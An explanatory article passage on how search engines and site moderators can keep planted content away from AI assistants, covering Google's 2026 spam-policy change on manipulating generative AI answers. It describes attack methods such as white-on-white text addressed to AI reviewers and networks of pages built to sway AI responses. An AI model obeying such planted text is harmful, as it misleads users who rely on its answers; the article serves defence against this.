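A search engine can keep planted pages out of its results before an assistant reads them. On May 15, 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its policies. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google called this a clarification that its existing rules also apply to AI answers.

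Several of those rules fit known cases. Google forbids white text on a white background, the method used in some research papers to address AI reviewers. It also forbids publishing many unoriginal pages mainly to influence rankings, which seems to describe the French advertising agency's network. However, its ban on hidden text exempts text meant only for screen readers, which blind people use, so an assistant that deleted everything a sighted visitor can't see would lose some honest content.

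The rules prohibit manipulation rather than inaccuracy, so the hiking club's outdated page breaks none of them. The stranger's page breaks the new wording if the stranger wrote it to influence Google's AI answers, but Google would have to infer that intent from a single page that looks like local news. It has much more evidence of intent when someone publishes thousands of pages.

Google enforces the policies with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from its results. That could also protect other companies' assistants, if they get their results from Google. But Google can't take a page off the web or decide what ChatGPT and Claude retrieve through other search engines. India TV, summarising the BBC's reporting, says some chatbots have begun to add warnings or skip questionable sites. It also says OpenAI and Anthropic didn't comment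 on how they deal with spam.

The site that hosts the text can delete it. On a forum, moderators are often in the best position to delete a comment, because they can see that the account behind it has suddenly started praising an unknown product in every thread. Assistants that have already copied the comment may keep citing it for days after the moderators delete it.
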